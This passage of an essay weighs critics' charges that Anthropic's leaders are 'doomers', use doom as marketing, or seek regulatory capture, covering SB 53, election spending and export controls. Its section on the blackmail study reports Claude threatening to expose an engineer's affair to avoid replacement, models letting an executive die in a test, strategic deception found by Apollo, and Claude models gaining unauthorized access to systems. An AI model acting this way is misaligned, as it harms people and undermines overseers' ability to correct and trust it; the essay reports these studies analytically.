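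People who call Amodei a "doomer" may mean that he is a fanatic or that he is cynically selling fear. These accusations contradict each other, because a fanatic believes what he says. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's impression, but even Shapira, who thinks Anthropic's existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI, agrees that its employees are genuinely worried.

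In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) also treats AI leaders as sincere but attacks their temperament. He writes that "some people are just crazy" and calls today's AI leaders "jittery and off-putting". He wants the public to treat them as fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong.

### Testing the word on five people

The estimates in this table are not all for the same outcome. Amodei's, for example, covers any disaster on the scale of civilization, while Musk's is for the end of humanity.

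| Person | Estimate | Preferred policy | Do critics call him a doomer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% | Build frontier models, with compulsory tests and a speed limit | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | An international halt to superintelligence | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20%, or over 50% going by his own impression alone | Far more safety research, and no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe | Yes |
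| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Open research, with rules for products | No, he uses the word of others |
| Elon Musk | About 10 to 20% | Build frontier models, but slow the industry down | Seldom |

It is easy to tell whom the word "doomer" fits at the extremes. Soares co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his view resembles the original doomers' view, except that he thinks people can still avoid the disaster by not building the technology. LeCun is not a doomer under any definition, since he said that AI was less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid.

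Amodei and Musk give similar estimates, and both run companies that build frontier models. Curi and Caputo report that both have called for AI development to slow down. Altman and Hassabis have too. Yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of doomerism, after he had fallen out with the administration. Their use of the label seems to depend at least as much on politics as on beliefs about AI.

It is hard to sort people by a single number. In 2024 Hinton said his own impression was that the risk exceeded 50%, but he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20% because other experts are less worried. Whether he falls above or below a cutoff of 30%, for example, depends on how much weight he gives to people who disagree with him.

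There is also no obvious cutoff for how high someone's estimate of the risk must be to make them a doomer. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, within 100 years. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures. If an estimate of 10% makes someone a doomer, the word describes a large share of the field rather than a fringe.

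It is even harder to apply the word to a whole company, because people who work at the same one can disagree widely about the risk. Among people who have worked at Anthropic, co-founder Benjamin Mann gave a range of 0 to 10% in 2025, and David Duvenaud, who used to lead a safety team there, gave 85%. Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade.

### The best case for the label

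A defender of the word "doomer" can say that it names a real group with a shared history. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) uses it for a coalition that wants to slow AI because it fears AI will destroy humanity. Landau-Taylor traces the coalition's ideas from debates among academics and internet users to the rationalists and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Effective altruists give to global health and animal welfare, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

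Anthropic has close ties to that world. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for a lot of AI safety research, and he now works at Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, have been among the largest funders of AI safety work. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who financed effective altruist causes and later went to prison for fraud, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022.

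The White House memo, which Curi and Caputo quote in part, presents these ties as sinister. Its writer called them "The Anthropic knot" and said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". He accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. That part of the memo is guilt by association, but the personal and financial ties are real.

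Anthropic's leaders play down the company's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said of the movement in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said he is not a member. These statements may accurately describe how they see themselves now, and most of Anthropic's thousands of employees probably joined for other reasons. But anyone who heard only these answers would badly underestimate how much the company's early leadership and funding owed to the movement.

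The label's defenders can also point out that people from this coalition usually want developers to test models for catastrophic dangers, disclose more and move more slowly. Amodei's call for a speed limit brought him closer to the campaigners than he had been a year earlier. Knowing that someone comes from this coalition helps predict which laws they will support.

Landau-Taylor also argues that these activists have only sped up AI development so far and are likely to do so again, a criticism that should worry the coalition itself. "Only" is too strong, since people with these worries also created much of the field of AI safety research. But fear of AI did help inspire OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI counts against the idea that worrying about AI naturally slows it down.

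### The best case against it

The label "doomer" groups Anthropic with people who want to stop the company. Calling both Amodei and Soares doomers obscures the disagreement that matters most, which is whether anyone should be building superintelligence at all.

Not everyone called a doomer shares this history, either. Hinton spent his career in academic computer science and at Google, and began to worry late, as he watched language models improve. Their arguments also differ. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they can find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". A movement can have a common history without an agreed argument, but then refuting one member's argument does not refute the rest.

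Where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true. Effective altruists might have noticed a real danger early because they went looking for neglected problems, or they might have talked one another into a mistake. To tell which, someone has to examine the claims about AI.

Sharp does examine some of them, and those parts of his column are much better than the parts about who is crazy. He argues that making a biological weapon is very hard in practice, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are reasons to think some routes to disaster are harder than they sound. They don't rule out the slower danger that people come to depend on AI systems they can no longer supervise.

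Sharp also points to a record of false alarms. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it turned out to be fairly harmless. That is a good reason to discount Amodei's warnings somewhat. But Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" soon after quoting Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents. That warning is fairly specific, and in it Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If nothing close to that is possible by September 2027, people will have good reason to trust Amodei less.

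### How Anthropic's leaders answer

In July 2025 Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much more successfully a few years later, so he felt he understood very well the harm delay could do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he is indifferent to the benefits of AI, but it doesn't address his estimate of the danger. His objection to the part about slowing down is also weaker now, because he is asking the whole industry to slow down.

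More often, Anthropic's leaders have tried to sound like optimists who take precautions. Clark titled the October 2025 essay that provoked Sacks "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rebutted Sacks's accusations later that month and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (The News International, 2026) describes his June 2026 response to people who call his warnings advertising.

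Amodei has also used the word against others. He warned readers against "doomerism" in January 2026, and eight months later Trump's allies were applying the word to him. He used it for people who think doom is inevitable, which doesn't describe him, because he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that things will go well. But he had helped keep the insult respectable, and Soares and others who want a halt could fairly complain that he, much like his own critics, used it to dismiss people more worried than himself.

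## The charge that warnings of danger are marketing

Some critics think Anthropic's leaders are too shrewd to be doomers. They accuse the company of doom marketing, meaning that it warns about AI to advertise how powerful its products are. They argue that software that could end the world must be able to do almost anything. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that software capable of ending civilization should have no trouble with a customer's office email. In the critics' view, the warnings also suggest to investors that they could own part of the most important technology in history, and to engineers that no other job matters as much.

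The strong version of the charge is that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings, or believe them much less than they say. The weak version is that the leaders do believe the warnings, but the company issues more of them than it otherwise would because they are good for business. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the weak charge and thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

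The weak version of the charge doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose a company's researchers honestly report five alarming findings and five reassuring ones. Journalists write about the alarming five, and the company notices that the coverage helps it recruit. Next time it promotes alarming findings harder, and the public ends up with a more frightening picture than the researchers have.

Some warnings also make better advertisements than others. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's summary of what AI companies promise investors: AI will do your job, your boss will fire you, and the boss and the AI company will split your salary. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs is close to the same prediction, presented as a harm. A warning about extinction is a less direct advertisement, since customers don't want that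 outcome. A report that a model lies or disobeys has little value as an advertisement because it describes a defect.

### Critics in government and industry

Critics said much the same about OpenAI before most people had heard of Anthropic. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that scaring off customers "isn't a concern when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the service. It also recalls a similar argument about Facebook, that people who said targeted messages had swung the 2016 election were unintentionally telling advertisers that Facebook's advertising works.

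In May 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* complained that companies like Anthropic warn about AI "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". The order of events doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money. Anthropic's sales were growing very fast that spring, which would have attracted investors anyway, and Meta spends enormous sums on AI but rarely mentions extinction.

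David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of releasing frightening research alongside new models. One of his examples is the blackmail study that came out with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the warnings are wrong. He told Axios (2026) that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy. The News International reports that he also accused chief executives who predict huge job losses of having a "God complex" and of making it harder for the industry to hire. His complaint about hiring seems to conflict with the charge that frightening talk is marketing that attracts staff. Both could be true if the talk draws worried researchers to Anthropic and puts other people off the industry.

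Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is another of these critics. He and Huang have business interests of their own. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, which a government alarmed about AI might restrict, and Nvidia sells more chips if customers think AI is powerful and legislators think it is safe. Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic when it went public, so Huang profits if Anthropic's warnings do work as marketing.

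### What the blackmail study found

The study that Sacks complained about takes up less than a page of the system card for Claude Opus 4, a 120-page report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a made-up company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

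Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied its values were different. Earlier models also tried blackmail, but less often.

The 84% applies to a scenario in which Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, not to its behavior in general. The researchers limited its options because Claude strongly preferred other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. Anthropic wrote that the model nearly always acted openly, that the behavior didn't seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary use, and that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk". Willison, in *System Card*, quotes the company's statement that such extreme actions were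 "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

The same document reported an arguably more worrying result. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that an early version of the model strategically deceived people more than any other frontier model the group had studied, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic blamed this largely on a fault that made the early version too obedient to harmful instructions. The company said it had since mostly corrected the fault, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model.

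The headlines were less careful than the system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also quotes Anthropic's executives trying to reassure people. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at the company, said of the finished model, "I think we ended up in a really good spot". Amodei said that models were not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity.

A month later Anthropic published a follow-up on 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, models from OpenAI and xAI in 80%, and DeepSeek's in 79%. In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

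Anthropic again explained that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. But it also wrote that the models "calculated it as the optimal path", a dramatic way to describe a choice between two options. After a month of headlines about Claude, the follow-up also benefited Anthropic commercially by showing that rivals' models behaved almost as badly.

Sacks is right that the original study came out with a product. But a system card reports on that product, so launch day is the natural time to publish it. If Anthropic had withheld the result until later, critics could reasonably have accused it of hiding a fault from its customers.

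### "Doom trolling"

Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a guest essay that The New York Times published in June 2026. He means that AI companies solemnly describe the harm their models will cause "while acting helpless to do anything about it". He was responding to Anthropic's post on recursive self-improvement, which many readers took as a call for a worldwide pause. As he points out, Anthropic said only that slowing down would be good if it were possible, and that it would have to keep going as long as less cautious developers did.

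Newport argues that the companies' warnings have only two possible explanations, both monstrous. If the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work immediately and spend everything they have on stopping the others. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, perhaps by making the technology look powerful before a share sale or by appealing to engineers who already fear AI.

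A third possibility, the participation argument, is that a company believes in the danger but also believes that stopping would make it worse. Newport rejects this argument, saying that the American biotechnology industry lobbied for limits instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's ethics, but if it succeeds, it shows that the company is reckless, not that it is pretending.

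In *Dear AI Companies*, his summary of the essay, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report about its fear that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames. Nobody would take that as a boast, because a risk of fire doesn't make a truck better at towing. The comparison effectively shows how strange Anthropic's behavior is, but it makes the marketing explanation less plausible. Newport says no reasonable consumer company would act like this, presumably because it would lose customers.

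By September, Newport had largely moved to a different explanation. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and several of the company's researchers had publicly agreed with his warning. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that leaders like Altman and Amodei want to bring about a superintelligence they think will either heal or destroy the world. He says that they could stop building the most dangerous kind of AI agent with almost no effect on their projected revenue, and that they are "acting outside market interest". People who ignore their market interest because of a quasi-religious belief are not marketing, although Newport still accuses them of bragging.

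### The objection from the left

Richard Seymour makes the left-wing case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere, but he argues that their fears make AI seem to deserve a huge share of society's resources and draw attention away from the damage it is already doing.

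Seymour also thinks the fears rest on a confusion. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers use "goals" as a convenient way to describe regular behavior, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. The blackmail study is weak evidence against him, because the researchers had told Claude to think about its goals. But a system can be dangerous without wanting anything, since an engineer who received the threat would have the same problem whether Claude had a real goal or only behaved as if it did.

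In a companion article, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating what AI can do causes a more practical harm: armies and hospitals start using it before it is ready, and users who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. This argument applies best to exaggerated claims about competence, since a warning that nobody can reliably control AI models is a reason to keep them out of hospitals.

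Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. In experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not make people less worried about those harms. Such talk could still distract legislators and journalists, who have limited time. The left is also divided over warnings of existential risk. Two weeks before Marcetic's article, Garrison Lovely wrote in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI does pose existential risks, and that managing them will mean taking on the AI industry's power.

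### The replies

Amodei answered the charge in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, the week Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. He said that in every interview he talks about possible remedies, from tax policy to new kinds of jobs, but that social media reduces this to three-second clips that look like a marketing stunt. The News International quotes him as saying that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming".

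Most of this answer was about jobs, the subject on which his warnings most resemble a sales pitch. It is a good reply to the accusation that he only frightens people, but a company that proposes a tax to help unemployed workers is still telling investors that its product will replace workers.

Amodei returned to the subject in August in a long post on X, which was unusual for him because he mostly avoids social media (Ma, 2026). In the part that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said the public dislikes AI because people have distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that warnings from AI leaders are not the main cause. He didn't think a cheerful advertising campaign would win back trust, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

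Finbarr Timbers, an AI researcher who writes about the industry, has also argued that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. The simplest evidence is that the founders voiced their fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, almost seven years before Anthropic released Claude to the public. The paper was about accidents rather than extinction, but it does not seem to have been promoting a product.

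The evidence from Anthropic's first years is less clear. The company had no product in 2021, but it needed investors. Some of the first, such as Jaan Tallinn, already cared deeply about AI safety, so talking about danger may have helped raise the money. The founders' early record counts against the charge that they invented their fear for marketing, but not against the weaker charge that the company exaggerates it.

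### Testing for sincerity

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives something up to make it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon left Anthropic about two months before its record share sale to warn that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio counts even this resignation as part of the sales pitch. It may have had that effect, but if quitting and asking colleagues to stop counts as marketing, it is hard to imagine a warning that wouldn't.

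Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but his statements supporting Coxon were also awkward for the company. He put the risk of extinction above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That might persuade an investor that the technology will be powerful, but it wouldn't reassure them that Anthropic can control it. Olson points to a similar admission by Amodei, that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. As Newport himself says in his June essay, statements like these could also hurt the company in court, where a victim's lawyers could use them to show that it knew about the danger.

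Private statements would be even more informative, because people have less reason to perform for their colleagues. Outsiders see few such statements but can compare insiders' accounts. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher quoted by Newport, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the leaders were inventing the danger to fool everyone else, senior employees would presumably be less concerned. Marks has an interest in defending his employer, but Coxon and Ivan Vendrov, who have both left Anthropic and criticize it harshly, also think many of its people are sincere.

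The timing of Anthropic's warnings is a weak test of whether they are marketing, because the company released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come shortly before one or the other. Amodei's estimates over a longer period are more useful. Anthropic's value rose enormously between October 2023 and September 2025, but the 25% he gave at the end of that period was still within his original range of 10 to 25%. If he had been using the estimate as marketing, he would have had reasons to change it, either to make the product sound stronger or to calm nervous customers.

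All this makes the strong version of the charge unlikely. The weak version is harder to test because it is about how often and how prominently a company says things it believes.

### The "hard questions" advertisement

In July 2026 Anthropic warned of AI's dangers in an advertisement that ran during a World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a burning house, then what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd with software scanning people's faces. A voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions". Sam Altman wrote that he had thought the ad was satire.

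The advertisement fails the test of cost, because companies pay for advertising when they expect to gain from it. It appeared four months before Anthropic's shares went on sale. It also gave viewers very little information. Anthropic used headstones to suggest mass death, but its accompanying announcement did not mention extinction or say how likely the company thought such a disaster was. Anthropic also did not answer the question about the brakes.

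Anthropic used this advertisement to sell its trustworthiness more than its power, and it had reason to think the public wanted an AI company it could trust. In a survey of 52,000 Americans, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth as one of the best ways to make AI benefit humanity. A company that appears to share the public's fears can hope to be trusted when other AI companies are not. The weak version of the charge therefore fits this advertisement well.

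Anthropic promised in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it takes in response to people's questions, and to be clear about where it falls short. If it reports real failures, the campaign will have been more than an advertisement. Three weeks later, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. That disclosure is better evidence of candor than the film, because it gave customers a specific reason to worry about Claude.

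### The warnings about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release could do severe damage, and gave access to only a few organizations. This kind of warning works best as an advertisement because the danger comes directly from the model's ability. Newport mentions a "jaded interpretation" that the warning was a publicity stunt, and asks why Anthropic couldn't have added its June safeguards in April. Amodei says better protections took time to build.

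Outsiders could check this warning much sooner than a prediction about extinction. Willison, who often criticizes AI companies' claims, wrote in April that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". The Trump administration also took the danger seriously in June, when it put the new versions of the model on an export-control list and forced Anthropic to shut off access temporarily. The shutdown was expensive for Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the warning was a publicity stunt. The July attack on Hugging Face then showed that AI could break into a real company without a person directing each step. By September, Newport himself was warning about hacking agents.

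Amodei's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 were a false alarm, but Anthropic's warning about Mythos was much closer to the truth. Newport says the Mythos warning also strengthened Anthropic's reputation as the safety-conscious leader in AI. A true warning can help a company's reputation as easily as a false one, and it is less likely to embarrass the company later.

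## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also accuse Anthropic of frightening legislators into writing laws that suit it. This would be regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry steers regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Nearly every large company lobbies for convenient rules, so the charge means little until someone names a specific law and works out who would pay for it.

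### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind the charge in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". At the time, many economists assumed that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler treated regulation as a product. Governments can force people to do things, and businesses try to buy the use of that power with campaign money and other political help. Because newcomers can claim subsidies too, established businesses would rather have a rule that keeps newcomers out, or one that exempts existing firms so that only newcomers pay to comply.

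Industries often get their way because a few firms each have a lot at stake and everyone else has very little. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of three companies and costs 300 million people $2 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but the companies will hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to Congress about $2.

Stigler overstated his case, and his evidence was thin. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that industries use regulation to keep competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese also point out that he assumed private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both better than no rule would.

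To show that Anthropic is guilty of regulatory capture, a critic has to show that a law would burden its rivals more than itself, that Anthropic had real influence over the law, and that the law would do the public more harm than good. Bad motives aren't enough. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they sold more. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, with company executives as the bootleggers. Anthropic's leaders could have both kinds of motive, but people would still have to judge a law by its effects.

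### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

The best-known version of the charge came in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that when we turn on the light, we instead see "true creatures", and that some people are spending a great deal of money to persuade us that they are only clothes.

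He called himself an optimist because he expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought. He was also "deeply afraid". One of his examples was a 2016 experiment in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. He saw the same problem in modern language models, which were beginning to help build their successors.

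His policy proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to spend more time listening to labor groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to make demands of companies like his. He said people worried about jobs, for example, should "force us to share economic data". Such rules would apply to Anthropic as much as to anyone else, and wouldn't stop a startup from training a model.

A suspicious reader could find more evidence in another passage, where Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready. This could be a plan to exploit fear, but someone who sincerely expected a crisis and didn't want legislators to improvise would also say it.

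David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

Clark said he found the attack perplexing, and that working with startups had helped persuade Anthropic that a federal standard was needed. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He said tens of thousands of startups used Claude, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies.

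The point about customers only partly answers Sacks. It covers startups that build apps on Claude, but he was also worried about those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic. The exemption is a better answer. Sacks also exaggerated his claim about the states, since legislators across the country considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software that Anthropic had little to do with.

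### The quarrel over a "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed it himself.

According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He thought it too simple to see all regulation as capture, as some people in Silicon Valley do, or as a check on corporate power, as people elsewhere do. Sacks answered that an AI agency would create long waits for model approval and hold the United States back against China. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks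 and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people are happy for the government to license drivers. He concedes that big chains can comply more easily than family restaurants can.

The comparison with restaurants makes regulation look like less of a barrier than it can be, because a new restaurant needs an inspection, not years of testing. Amodei prefers to compare AI models with aircraft, which better supports Sacks's charge. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, mainly because designing one costs so much, and certification adds to that cost. Waiting for approval would similarly hurt a newcomer with one AI model more than a company already selling a dozen. This is a good reason to keep the tests quick and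 exempt small developers, but few people would conclude from it that airliners should fly without certification.

### California's SB 53

Sacks's charge was mostly about state laws. The one Anthropic is proudest of supporting is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law is much less restrictive than the quarrel about it suggests, and it doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to release a model.

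The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to reach that total, so at $2 an hour the computing for one training run would cost around $140 million. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. These large developers must:

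- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish their reasons within 30 days if they make a material change to the framework
- summarize their risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators, whenever they release a new frontier model
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally

Smaller developers that train models above the computing threshold must publish a shorter report. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

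Anthropic's costs of complying with SB 53 are probably low. In a post about how it would comply, Anthropic said the law formalized practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The law places a greater burden on competitors that published less than Anthropic, but these include Google and Meta, which could easily afford to comply.

Suppose complying with SB 53 costs $10 million a year, which is probably too high. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it would pay about 0.015% of that. A company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 2%. One with $20 million in revenue would pay half of it if the law's main duties applied, but they don't. Stigler described rules that exempt established firms and make newcomers pay. SB 53 does roughly the opposite, although a company that grows past the threshold still faces a small disadvantage.

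The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 still risked entrenching the biggest companies, though it acknowledged that the law made some allowance for startups. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. Technology trade groups also opposed the bill. Most large AI companies were slow to support it, which suggests they did not see it as favoring them.

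Anthropic did have influence, though by Amodei's account not enough to get the stronger version it wanted. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft had a stronger provision that required independent audits starting in 2030, so that enough auditors would exist by then. The audits would have been an expensive burden on every large developer, including Anthropic, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

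The benefits of SB 53 are modest as well. Developers write their own frameworks, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. But it stops developers from quietly abandoning the frameworks they publish, and requires them to report accidents that the state might otherwise never hear of. The law costs so little that it doesn't have to achieve much to be worth having, so it is a poor example of regulatory capture.

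### Money for elections

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The best-funded group on the other side, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had separately set aside tens of millions of dollars for state elections.

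Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, later ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and a committee linked to Public First Action spent money supporting him.

Anthropic's donation is an attempt to buy influence, and supporting AI safety is no reason to call it something nicer. Voters are harmed if money gives a company more say than they have. But Stigler's theory applies best when an organized industry faces a public that isn't paying attention, and here rich companies funded both sides. The side that wanted fewer rules had more than six times as much money from one group alone, and Anthropic could have protected its profits more cheaply by joining that side.

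### Export controls

A better argument for capture is that Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. In January 2026 Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Chinese developers would bear much of the burden, and several of them give away models that compete with Claude. Nvidia and other chipmakers would lose sales. Anthropic might even find chips easier to get, because fewer buyers would compete for them. Stigler would expect a company to want a rule that weakens its rivals and makes its own supplies cheaper.

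Nvidia objected strongly, accusing Anthropic in 2025 of telling "tall tales" about smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Sacks also favored selling more American chips abroad, on the theory that China would otherwise build its own chip industry.

Anthropic estimates that this position has cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, because it refuses to sell Claude to companies under Chinese control. But the company hasn't had much influence. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a far better chip than it could sell there before, in return for a share of the revenue.

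Whether the limits serve the public depends on how dangerous the chips would be if the Chinese government had them, and on whether China would soon make equally good ones. The lost sales will seem trivial to someone who thinks advanced AI could decide a war, but someone who thinks it is an ordinary product will see a company asking the government to cripple its foreign competitors. Anthropic has such a direct interest in the limits that other people should do most of the arguing for them.

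### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic later asked for rules much stronger than SB 53. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would require large developers to hire independent evaluators, and it suggests several ways a government agency could block dangerous models.

The proposal would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier proposal, in which Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. Raising the threshold to $500 million exempts more of Anthropic's smaller rivals, which counts against the claim that it wants to crush them.

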